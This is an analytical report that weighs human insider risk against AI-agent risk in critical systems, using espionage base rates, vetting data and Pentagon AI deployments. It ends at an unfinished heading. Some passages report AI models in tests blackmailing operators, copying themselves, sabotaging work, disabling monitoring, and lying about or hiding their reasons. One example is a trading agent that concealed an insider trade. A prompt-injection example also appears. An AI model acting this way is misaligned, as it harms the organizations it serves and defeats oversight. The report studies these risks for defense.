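# Weighing human insider risk against AI misbehavior when automating critical decisions

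## What changes when authority passes from people to an AI system

Some jobs give people the power to take high-consequence actions, meaning actions whose misuse could kill people, cause very large losses or do irreversible damage. For example, a bank employee can release a very large payment, and an engineer can disconnect part of a city from the electricity grid. Organizations have mostly dealt with this danger by choosing carefully who gets authority, which is the practical ability to make an action happen without anyone else's consent. They vet candidates by checking records, finances and references before granting access, and they repeat the checks afterwards.

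Organizations are now giving some of this work to AI agents, which are AI models that can take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. Before an agent takes over a high-consequence action, someone has to decide whether it should by comparing its risks with those of keeping people in the job. Vetted people do sometimes spy, steal and sabotage. The AI system brings risks of its own, with a much shorter history to judge them by. Handing over the action also shifts influence towards people who never worked in the control room or the payments office, such as the engineers who train the model and the administrators who write its instructions.

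### What counts as an insider

Security officers call a trusted person who does harm an insider. The standard US definition of insider threat comes from the National Insider Threat Task Force, the interagency body that guides federal programs to counter it. Its 2012 policy defines it as the risk that someone will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The harm can be espionage, terrorism, unauthorized disclosure of secrets, or the loss or degradation of a department's resources. The definition doesn't require malice, so it covers a clerk who sends a classified file to the wrong address as well as a spy.

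In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define insider risk in terms of trust instead. Paul Martin used to run the British government agency that advises on protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They write that an organization trusts people by giving them access to things it values, such as data, money or buildings, and that an insider is a person who betrays that trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They extend this definition to AI by changing "person" to "entity". Insider risk is then the security risk that comes from trusting a human or an AI system, and they measure security risk as the harm likely to arise if nobody takes further action.

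Martin and Mercer count unwitting insiders and treat intention as a matter of degree, although the word "betrays" sounds deliberate and so seems to exclude a careless clerk. The broad reading also suits AI systems better, because an organization can decide whether to guard against a model without first settling whether it has intentions. An insider is then a person or AI system that has legitimate access and uses it in a way that harms the organization, knowingly or not.

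Official rules do not yet reflect the broad reading. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most US frameworks refer to "a person" or to "personnel". The memo is from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. An agency could follow its insider-threat program fully and never check the AI agent working on the same files as its staff.

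### Misalignment, compromise and honest error

An AI system can cause the same blackout or the same leak for quite different reasons.

Misalignment means a model pursues something its developer or deployer did not intend, without anyone directing it to. The closest human equivalent is an employee who acts on a private grievance or conviction.

A model is compromised when someone without the right to steer its behavior does so, even if the model has no unwanted goals of its own. Martin and Mercer discuss this under "external influence", where they also place human spies whom a foreign state recruits or coerces. Compromise can happen before deployment, when an adversary arranges for an organization to acquire a doctored system, or afterwards, when an attacker sends the system a message telling it to forget its earlier instructions and reveal the managers' salaries.

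An AI system can also make mistakes while pursuing the right goal for the right people. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misaligned actions, but note that a mistake can still expose classified information. In one of the real incidents they cite, from 2025, a Google agent wiped a user's entire hard drive after misreading an instruction to clear a cache.

The distinction between ordinary error, misalignment and compromise matters because evidence about one is of little use in assessing the others. Ordinary errors tend to show up in routine testing, given enough trials. A misaligned model might behave well in tests and differently in use, and an attacker chooses when and how to act. A thousand clean runs in a simulator are therefore decent evidence about error but much weaker evidence about compromise.

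It can be hard to tell whether a real case is misalignment or error. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model, acting as a stock trader, received an insider tip and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid its reasons when it reported to its manager. This looks like the behavior of a scheming employee, which would make it misalignment. Martin and Mercer offer a more mundane reading that puts it closer to error. The prompt gave the model the goal of making money and mentioned management's disapproval, but the model did not conclude, as most people would, that it should do what management wants. The victim of the trade is harmed either way, but the distinction matters to a security officer, since clearer instructions might fix an error and leave a misaligned goal in place.

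### Protection before and after trust

Martin and Mercer sort the tools of personnel security, the practice of managing human insiders, into a three-part model. They had set out the model earlier in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI.

*Pre-trust measures* come before the organization decides to trust someone. For a job applicant, they include confirming identity, searching criminal records, checking work history, and sometimes looking for large debts or ties to hostile groups. *In-trust measures* apply once the person has access. They include software that monitors the network for unusual behavior and a confidential channel for colleagues to raise concerns. *Foundations*, such as governance and workplace culture, support both. Monitoring, for example, is of little use if nobody is responsible for acting on its warnings.

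In-trust measures matter more than the word "vetting" suggests, because even thorough screening before someone joins cannot detect an intention that has not yet formed. Most known human insiders turned harmful after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer, and deliberate infiltration is less common.

An AI system's behavior and access can change over time, as an employee's can. An update or exposure to new data may change its behavior. Well-meaning developers may also modify its instructions bit by bit until it does something nobody planned, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". Employees who change roles often keep their old permissions, and an AI system might gain more permissions by persuading a manager that it needs them to do its work.

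The pre-trust column transfers less well. Martin and Mercer say that none of the usual checks on an applicant maps directly onto an AI system, which has no debts and no criminal record. They suggest some loose analogues. The document a developer publishes about a model's purpose and test results could serve as a sort of CV, and the place where a model was built might matter in roughly the way nationality does. Martin and Mercer do not show that any of these analogues predicts harm. An AI system is easier to test in one respect, because it doesn't tire and testers can put it through far more trials than a human applicant would sit for.

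### Are AI systems insiders like any other?

Pistillo and colleagues think AI models resemble human insiders closely enough to justify acting at once. They argue that an insider has authorized access and takes actions that can do damage, and that AI models now have such access and are capable of such actions. Their access includes classified networks and the cleared staff who work on them. In tests, models have tried to pass information to outsiders, blackmail the people running them, sabotage their assigned work and copy themselves elsewhere. Some have also lied about what they did or tried to switch off the monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. It might even be larger at present, since programs exist to catch human insiders and hardly any exist for AI ones.

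This argument depends on the word "functionally". A leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it, so an organization that guards against only one kind of leaker has a gap. That reasoning is hard to fault as a case for extending the rules to AI systems, but it does not show that AI models cause harm as often as people do, or that the same checks would stop them. Pistillo and colleagues partly concede this, noting that bad behavior in controlled, adversarial tests does not necessarily mean that models will behave that way in deployment. Yet they write in their closing section that AI models "have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel", which goes further than their argument supports. Showing that AI models could do similar damage is much weaker than showing that they behave similarly. Readers should also know that Apollo's own researchers produced a good share of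 the experiments the memo relies on, and that the memo recommends testing of the kind Apollo does, though neither fact makes the memo wrong.

Martin and Mercer are more wary of the analogy. They see "profound differences" between humans and AI, and value the comparison mainly as a source of ideas to test. Several of these differences affect security. Most AI systems can act on physical objects only through something else, such as an infrastructure control system, though an agent in a power grid would have that access. A human insider can go to prison, but nobody has worked out what it would mean to hold an AI system accountable, or who should answer in its place. That weakens deterrence, which for human staff works partly through fear of detection. Martin and Mercer's AI version of deterrence is aimed at outsiders who might tamper with the system.

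A 2025 paper calls the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both humans and AI systems, and many personnel security practices have little empirical support. Research on human insiders can at least draw on a century of psychology. No comparable science of AI behavior existed when the paper was written, and the work since then has moved quickly but is still young.

Martin and Mercer still think an AI insider might be harder to catch than a human one, because it works faster and its training data may include every published insider case. They also call for action now. Both papers support some form of insider controls for AI systems, so they differ less in practice than their wording suggests. They disagree about how far evidence from human insiders applies to AI. If AI systems were similar enough to human insiders, an organization could use its records on people to predict how models will behave.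 Martin and Mercer's caution seems the better guide. The definition of an insider applies to AI systems, but the rates of harm and the effectiveness of each check need separate evidence.

### AI on US military networks

The most visible case of this handover is in the US military. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, grades its computing environments by "Impact Level". IL6 is for information up to the secret level, and IL7 is for highly restricted data. In May 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy AI on IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear at the time what the systems would do there or when they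 would start.

The Pentagon was already using AI on its classified networks. Anthropic, the first company to deploy models there, fell out with the department over contract terms that would have barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and began replacing its models. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the transition was complete by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The completed part included all the work on Maven, Palantir's military data and targeting system. Michael also said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake.

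The large user numbers in the press are for GenAI.mil, a separate, unclassified platform. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that figure in September. In May the department had counted 1.3 million users since the launch five months earlier. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the platform's commercial models are cleared for IL5 data and that more than 3 million service members, civilians and contractors are eligible to use it. The department says its personnel have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there. But one official told DefenseScoop in September that the platform did not let them build agents or connect it to an inbox, so the headline count is a poor guide to how much these systems can do unaided.

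In October, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, described a task force that trains AI agents for jobs such as network analyst, runs them in a sealed test environment and then lets them work inside the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them. "We're treating each one of these agents just like a human operator," Eubank said (DefenseScoop, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). The command loosens the agents' restrictions as they learn, and Eubank said none had strayed so far. That is encouraging, but the task force dates only from April and the agents' roles are narrow, so their clean record is better evidence about everyday error than about misalignment or a determined attacker.

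The Pentagon has launched a pilot in which AI will manage classification processes and the handling of sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

These accounts document AI systems' access much better than their authority. None describes an AI system that can take an irreversible action with no human able to refuse. But access can also give a system authority. A system that can read secrets and has some way to send data out already has the authority to leak them, whatever its assigned role.

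### The control room

Suppose a utility runs a control room where 60 vetted operators can cut power to a city. They need that ability because when demand exceeds supply, disconnecting some customers can keep the rest of the grid from collapsing. But the same command could kill people if used wrongly on a freezing night.

The utility therefore has a two-person rule, which requires two authorized parties to agree before the action can happen. Strictly speaking, operators have authority over the city's power only when two of them agree. An operator with a grudge must recruit a colleague, deceive one or find a way around the rule.

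Now the utility is considering giving the job to an AI agent, which would read the grid's sensors continuously and could react in seconds, at any hour. In the simplest version of the plan, the agent would act without anyone's approval. The city would no longer face the risk that one of the 60 operators would abuse the job because of gambling debts or a quarrel with a manager, but it would also lose the protection of the two-person rule. A supplier's engineer who can alter the model, or an outsider who can feed it false instructions, might then be able to black out the city without persuading any operator to help.

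The managers have personnel files on the 60 operators and the supplier's test results on the agent. Before they can compare the two risks (the arithmetic is in "Comparing the two risks on one scale"), they need to know how often people in such positions do serious harm.

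## Estimating how often trusted people cause harm

The base rate for people in a role is the number of known harmful incidents divided by the number of people who held the role and by the number of years covered. This is the chance that one trusted person causes such an incident in one year.

The utility's managers can't tell from a clean record alone whether the risk of an operator misusing the controls is negligible or serious. Suppose they have employed 60 operators at a time for 20 years, or 1,200 operator-years, without an incident. If each operator had a chance *p* of causing an incident in a given year, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^1200, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1 in 400. At that rate, 60 operators would cause an incident about every seven years on average.

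Estimates of how often trusted people cause harm have to rely on evidence from larger groups, and there isn't much of it. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024) notes that neither employers nor public authorities offer easily available datasets of the insiders they catch. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has collected more than 3,000 insider incidents, according to its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, but calculating a rate also requires a count of the people who could have caused them. For power grids and similar systems, DHS's *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013) lists the lack of reliable, shareable data as a problem in its own right. Espionage by Americans is better documented than most insider crime and has a usable denominator for calculating a rate.

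### American spies since 1947

The Pentagon's research center on personnel security, PERSEREC, has kept a database of American spies for three decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to describe 209 people, drawing on press accounts, books and other open sources. The report includes people convicted of espionage, along with some who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if the evidence that they had spied was clear.

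The 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later are the most relevant to a present-day estimate. About 60% volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the other 27, and friends or relatives recruited 11. The authorities intercepted 19 people before they had passed any information. The other 48 passed information, though 14 of them spied for less than a year.

Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 spies, or 55%. Herbig's summary gives 28%, but that figure is money's share of all the motives in her table, which lists several for many people. Money was the sole or main motive for 25 people, divided loyalties (a stronger commitment to another country or cause) for 24, and disgruntlement for 10. Two-thirds of the group received no payment.

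Cases have continued since then. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist who worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division. The Justice Department accused him of offering classified information to a foreign government and leaving some in a park for a contact who was really with the FBI. By that account, he was a volunteer whom investigators intercepted. In August 2025 a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a Navy sailor, of selling information about his ship to a Chinese intelligence officer who had approached him on social media. Both cases would fit into Herbig's tables, but two prosecutions can't change the rate much.

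### A rough rate for clearance holders

In the mid-2010s, the US government's published counts of people eligible for a security clearance ranged from about four to five million. Taking four million as a round average for the 26 years from 1990 to 2015 gives 104 million person-years. The espionage rate depends on which spies are counted.

| Spies counted | Number | Per million clearance holders per year |
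|---|---|---|
| Everyone who began in 1990–2015 | 67 | 0.64 |
| Those who passed information | 48 | 0.46 |
| Those who held a clearance when they began | 37 | 0.36 |

The last row is the proper match because the denominator contains only clearance holders. Of the other 30 people, 29 had no clearance and the status of one is unknown. The recent group includes a truck driver, a taekwondo instructor and a pizza parlor clerk. Of all spies since 1947 who had no current clearance, a third worked with an accomplice who had access, and about a quarter passed unclassified material, which can still be a crime.

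The known rate is therefore about one clearance holder in three million per year, or one in 1.6 million if everyone is counted in the numerator. Assuming an average of three or five million clearance holders instead would change these rates by a third at most. Other uncertainties are larger, so the estimate is only good to an order of magnitude.

The most obvious problem with these estimates is that they leave out spies who were never caught. Herbig acknowledges this, and her cases show how long detection can take. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and the public learned of it in 2013. Velazquez recruited Ana Montes, who reported to Cuba for 17 years while becoming the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on the country. Herbig's report omits anyone who started spying in 2010 and was still doing so undetected when she finished it.

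That delay also weakens one of Herbig's findings. The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the early Cold War group to 18% in the group since 1990, which she calls "heartening". But the data end in 2015, so someone who began in 2012 could not have reached five years by then. Some of the decline may be real, but these figures can't show how much of it is due to the cutoff.

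The spies who got caught may also differ from the ones who didn't. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of insider-threat research, describes one classification in which caught insiders are "low-end" and most of the "high-end" ones are assumed to be smarter and still at large. That is a plausible guess about people nobody has observed. If the authorities catch one spy in ten, the true rate is ten times the known one, but there is no good evidence for using a multiplier of ten rather than two or fifty.

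The measured rate also depends on what counts as spying, so a change in prosecution policy can raise it even if nobody behaves differently. Prosecutors have become more willing to treat leaks, export violations and unregistered work for foreign governments as espionage, and Herbig widened her database to include them. Traditional espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government, makes up 78% of the recent group, compared with 94% or 95% of the earlier groups.

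Clearance holders have already passed vetting, so their rate measures the risk that remains after screening. Someone comparing people with AI who lowers this rate because "our staff are vetted" counts the same protection twice.

### When people turn

An annual rate also doesn't show when malicious insiders become a threat. If most arrive with hostile plans, the risk is concentrated among new hires, but if most turn later, the estimate should include an employee of 15 years as much as a new one.

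*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), conducted for PERSEREC, examined 83 people who had deliberately removed Defense Department material, classified or not. All had been arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers independently coded each case from public sources, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

The researchers found that nine of the 83 had sought a particular job or career in order to take material, and found no evidence of this for the other 74. Nine in 83 is 11%, but that figure could be too low or too high. Public records are patchy, so some of the 74 may have had a plan that was never recorded. Some of the nine may not have been infiltrators in the ordinary sense, because the researchers' example of the behavior they were coding was refusing a promotion to keep access to secrets. An employee who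 first decided to take material after ten years in the job could do that too.

British evidence supports the same conclusion. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which Paul Martin once ran, reviewed insider cases from the UK and abroad to see how they had happened (CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*). It published the main findings in 2013 as the Insider Data Collection Study. The agency, now called the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), later drew on the study in an infographic to warn managers about employees who joined without malicious intent but whose loyalties later changed (NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015)).

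These estimates may be going out of date for some jobs. SC Magazine UK reports hundreds of documented cases in which North Korean operatives posed as remote workers to get hired, including at cybersecurity companies. These operatives were hostile from their first day. The 11% figure is therefore a less reliable guide for a company hiring remote programmers than for a control room whose operators turn up in person and have worked with the same colleagues for years.

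In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 20 of the 83 people had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion or a revoked clearance, that contributed to their decision to betray the trust placed in them. Money was the most common motive, but few showed signs of financial trouble, and the researchers attributed this motive to greed more than debt. In 32 cases someone noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and 21 of the 83 had discussed their actions with someone who wasn't involved. An operator's risk therefore presumably varies from year to year. It might rise sharply after a bad disciplinary hearing, and an average over a whole workforce hides such changes.

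The 83 cases also offer a rough check on the espionage rate. If we use the three million or more people eligible for GenAI.mil as a proxy for the size of the Defense Department's workforce, 83 offenders over 32 years come to about 0.9 per million per year. This is close to the figures for clearance holders, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the two PERSEREC studies share some people, including Montes, and both miss offenders who were never caught. Adding the 83 to Herbig's 67 would also count the shared people twice.

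### Sabotage of equipment

A control-room operator who wanted to do harm would be more likely to break something or switch it off than to spy, so spying is a poor stand-in for what the utility fears most.

The closest well-known precedent occurred at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp, Belgium. In August 2014 someone opened a valve and drained about 65,000 liters of lubricating oil from the steam turbine, which kept running and was badly damaged. The reactor stayed offline for more than four months, and press estimates put the cost above €100 million. The sabotage took place in the non-nuclear part of the plant and released no radiation. Suspicion fell on people with access to the site. The authorities treated it as deliberate but years later had not publicly identified a culprit.

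Conviction-based counts miss unsolved cases. Jaros and colleagues included only people who had been convicted or had pleaded guilty. A study of sabotage using the same rule would leave out Doel 4, although the damage there is undisputed. For physical sabotage, it makes more sense to count incidents than offenders, and to include unsolved incidents.

Other cases exist, but nobody has turned them into a rate. In a slide deck on insider threats, PERSEREC's director Eric Lang (2019) noted that employees and contractors had sabotaged nuclear facilities in many countries, for instance by arson, and that eight of the facilities were in the United States. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a paper on nuclear command systems, cites the scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who attribute many of the known nuclear sabotage cases to disgruntled workers. Those workers presumably wanted to send management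 a message rather than spread radioactivity. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Mitigation Preventive Measures*, Landers, Spence and colleagues (2023), specialists from American, British and French nuclear organizations, call malicious insider acts in the industry "rare events". They are probably right, but "rare" could mean one worker in ten thousand per year or one in ten million, and the difference matters a great deal to the utility.

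Schouten also describes a case where the number of trusted people is known, so a rate can be calculated. In 1991 Herbert Abrams examined the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then housed 1,700 nuclear weapons. About 1,000 of the 5,000 service members there, just over 20%, were certified under the program that screens people for work with nuclear weapons. Within one year, certified members were involved in a suicide, a murder-suicide and two murders. Four incidents among 1,000 people is a rate of 4,000 per million per year, roughly ten thousand times the espionage rate for clearance holders.

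That number shouldn't be used in a risk assessment. Abrams chose the cases to show the screening program failing, so the year was hardly random, and none of the four incidents involved misuse of a weapon from the stockpile. Someone who endangers themselves or their family may pose no danger to the submarine. Still, the example is a useful corrective to the espionage figures. Grave personal crises among screened people are common enough to show up at a single base in a single year, even though spying by clearance holders would rarely show up at that scale. The utility wants to know how often such a crisis leads someone to misuse the authority that comes with the job, but nobody seems to have that number.

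Rates can also vary by role within one site. According to a database cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. That might reflect the temptations of the job, or just the large number of guards. Either way, a rate for all employees could be badly wrong for those with the most access.

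### Why breach statistics don't help much

Managers looking for a quick number will probably come across statistics on data breaches first. These are plentiful and wildly inconsistent.

AVFirewalls' *Insider Risk Report 2025* (2025) claims that 77% of organizations faced insider-driven data loss in the past 18 months. The page promotes a report urging companies to strengthen their insider-risk and data-protection programs, and AVFirewalls sells security products. An older survey, commissioned by the data security company Clearswift, found that 74% of cyber incidents came from within companies (ITPro's *Insider threats make up 74% of business cyber security incidents*). Companies that sell protection against insiders benefit from high numbers. This gives them a reason to choose broad definitions and publicize the most alarming result, though it doesn't make their surveys false.

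Other sources give much lower figures. The research review *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) attributes 30% of the data breaches recorded in 2020 to internal actors. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* cites a 2013 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which staff deliberately caused 10% of companies' most serious breaches. In the same survey, 6% of respondents had suffered sabotage of systems or data.

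The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. The 77% is a share of organizations, and a company would count towards it even if it had one careless email and a thousand outside attacks. The 30% is a share of breaches, and the 10% leaves out accidents and minor incidents. None of them is the chance that a given employee does harm in a given year, and calculating that chance from a share would require the total number of breaches and the number of employees. The insider share of breaches can also rise because outside attacks have fallen, even if staff behave as before.

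The split between theft and sabotage is more useful to the utility. In Lang's breakdown of malicious insider attacks, 62% involved employees trying to profit from their employer's data while still in the job, 29% involved people who stole information as they left, and 9% involved saboteurs. If those figures are roughly right, a rate based on all insider cases would overstate sabotage roughly tenfold. However, they come from cyber-incidents at ordinary organizations, where insiders have plenty of data to steal and usually no way to black out a city.

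Breach figures also often mix malice with carelessness. Schouten argues that negligent insiders at nuclear facilities are probably more common than malicious ones and could do as much harm. The utility should estimate the two separately. Operators make honest mistakes often enough that the utility can count them, along with near misses, from the control room's own logs, which are a far better source than any national survey. The utility will need that error rate when it evaluates the AI agent, which will also make mistakes.

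### What the utility should write down

A defensible estimate of the rate of deliberate harm in the control room might range from one in a million to one in ten thousand per operator per year. The low end comes from the espionage and exfiltration records, rounded up slightly because they include only known offenders. The high end is a hundred times larger. It includes a factor of ten in case the authorities catch only a tenth of offenders, and another factor of ten because an operator with direct control of the grid has more opportunity to do harm than the average clearance holder, who may rarely handle anything valuable. Both factors are judgments, and a manager who disagrees with them can substitute others and see what changes.

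Across 60 operators, that range implies about one attempt every 17,000 years at the low end and one every 170 years at the high end. The range is uncomfortably wide, but the evidence needed to narrow it to a single figure doesn't exist.

The entry should also name the role and the act it covers, which here are an operator and a deliberate attempt to cut power to the city without good reason. It would not apply to the utility's guards, its remote IT contractors or the engineers who maintain the switches. It counts attempts, and under the two-person rule one operator's attempt isn't enough to cause a blackout.

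The bottom of the range is probably too low, because it is based on people who were caught, and for a crime other than sabotage. The top could be too high or too low. It already allows for undetected cases, and most insider crime seems to be theft, which would make the true figure lower. But Bangor is a reason not to treat one in ten thousand as an upper limit.

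## What screening and monitoring of personnel achieve

All 60 operators in the utility's control room passed a background check before they started, and the estimated risk of one in a million to one in ten thousand per year already reflects those checks. The managers might hope to lower the risk further by testing the operators more often or watching them more closely. They also want to know how much the existing checks reduce the risk, since an AI agent would take over the job without having passed any.

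### Searching for rare offenders

A screening test can classify most people correctly and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. The standard example comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The US Department of Energy requested this review of lie-detector tests because of security concerns at its laboratories.

The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The test catches 8 of the spies but also flags 1,598 loyal employees, which makes 1,606 people in all. The share of flagged people who are guilty is

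*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of guilty people the test flags, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. (The base rates for insider harm given earlier were annual. Here *b* is the share of employees who are spies on the day of the test.) In the example, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so the formula gives 0.0008 / 0.1606, or about 0.5%. For every spy it catches, the test flags 200 loyal people, and nothing in the test results distinguishes the spy from the others.

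The examiners could set a stricter threshold, so that only a very suspicious result counts as a failure. In the council's table, the stricter test flags 41 people, of whom 2 are spies. The share of spies among those flagged is ten times higher, at nearly 5%, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The stricter test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

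The base rate matters more than the quality of the test. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. So a police force could reasonably find the polygraph useful even though a laboratory would learn almost nothing from screening its staff with it.

Even these figures are too favorable to the polygraph. They are based on an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the National Research Council thought real screening was very unlikely to reach that. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. An examiner screening staff has no incident to ask about and must ask general questions, which honest people may interpret in different ways. Spies may also learn to control their responses.

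The council's more sensitive test would flag about 10 of the utility's 60 control-room operators. If one operator in 10,000 is planning sabotage at any given time, each flagged operator would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a saboteur. Suspending everyone flagged would leave the control room dangerously short of staff.

In the council's example, a flag still raises the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, which could justify a closer look. If a second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave about 6 spies among 262 flagged people, and a third such check would leave 5 among 46. But checks often make the same errors. An innocent person who is anxious in one interview will probably be anxious in the next, and a well-trained spy may be calm in both. Doctors can screen for rare diseases partly because they often have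 a much better follow-up test, but the council found no such test to follow the polygraph. It advised agencies that used polygraph screening at all to treat a failure only as a reason for detailed investigation, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

### Four programs for people in sensitive jobs

The polygraph is only one tool, and most personnel screening relies on records, interviews and observation by colleagues. Four US programs show the range.

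| Program | What it checks | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances, with continuous vetting | Criminal, financial and other records, foreign ties, drug use, personal conduct | Automated checks as records change, plus investigations when something serious turns up |
| Personnel Reliability Program, for work with nuclear weapons | Clearance, medical and psychological fitness, drug use, performance on duty | Day-to-day observation by supervisors, medical staff and colleagues |
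| Access authorization and fitness for duty at nuclear power plants | Identity, work history, credit, criminal record, references, a psychological assessment, drugs and alcohol | Random drug and alcohol tests, a yearly review by a supervisor, and new record checks every three to five years |
| Suitability checks for work with dangerous pathogens | An FBI check against a legal list of disqualifying facts, and an employer's assessment for the most dangerous agents | FBI check every three years, with continuing assessment by the employer |

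### What clearance vetting finds

Security clearance programs are by far the largest of these programs and have the most published data. Under the old system, investigators re-examined people with a secret clearance every ten years and people with a top-secret clearance every five, according to the Department of War. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces those reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks on cleared people between formal reviews. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, ended the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Contractors with clearances must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, under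 a policy that DCSA (2026) announced in May.

Continuous vetting can reveal problems years before a periodic reinvestigation would. In one example from Air Force Times' *All DOD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021), the system found that an employee was wanted for attempted murder, five and a half years before the next reinvestigation was due. Continuous vetting covered about 4.18 million people in fiscal year 2025, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025), and by the third quarter of fiscal 2026 it covered 78% of the vetted federal workforce. But the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the vetting reform, rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", citing delays in improving the system.

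One delay is in handling alerts. The backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). An alert about a wanted employee offers no protection until someone reads it. Delays also affect innocent employees. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs.

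Most alerts are minor. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one recent quarter and classed 92% as low risk. It classed 2% as high risk, but that still came to about 10,000 alerts.

Data on how many people these checks remove are hard to find. ClearanceJobs (2021) published figures that a lawyer had obtained through a records request. They show that the Defense Department denied or revoked an average of 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019, and 3,793 in fiscal 2020. That year the department's adjudication office decided 1,025,005 cases, according to DOD CAF's *FY20 Year in Review* (2021), so about 0.4% ended in denial or revocation. The following year the figures were 1,810 out of 836,461, or 0.2%, according to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*. The case totals for both years include decisions about job suitability and access cards as well as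 clearances, and the denial and revocation counts combine rejected applicants with people who lost a clearance they already had.

The newest public count, from DCSA records in American Oversight's *DOD Records of Security Clearance Revocations and Suspensions* (2025), lists 281 revocations and 95 suspensions between January 20 and March 24, 2025. If that pace were typical, there would be about 1,600 revocations a year, or one for every 2,600 people under continuous vetting.

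*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, from a job site for cleared workers, calculates that continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people in one quarter of fiscal 2026. For 4.18 million people, that rate would give roughly 190,000 alerts a year, or more than a hundred for each revocation. The comparison is rough because the alert and revocation figures come from different years. An alert can also do some good without leading to revocation, for instance by prompting someone to deal with a debt. But known espionage by clearance holders runs at only one or two cases a year, so practically all of these alerts must concern something else.

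The reasons for removal differ from the reasons people spy. In 2017 the government cited financial problems in 378 of 486 clearance denials for contractors, according to Jones. Debt might make someone easier to bribe, but greed mattered more than debt in the exfiltration study by Jaros and colleagues. Credit checks are good at finding people who can't pay their bills, but much worse at finding people who are greedy but not in debt.

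None of these numbers shows that vetting prevents harm. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported in *Personnel Vetting* (2021) that officials had not assessed how well the automated checks performed. Congress ordered performance measures in December 2022, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued guidance on them in November 2023. But when GAO examined 305 statistics from seven agencies for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), it found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Jones cites one case from the audit in which an agency had reported 839 top-secret decisions for contractors in a quarter, while its own case records showed 142.

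The adjudication office reviews a sample of its decisions, and it found 97.3% of them satisfactory in fiscal 2020. That figure measures whether staff applied the rules properly, but it can't show whether the people they approved turned out to be trustworthy.

### Nuclear weapons, power plants and pathogens

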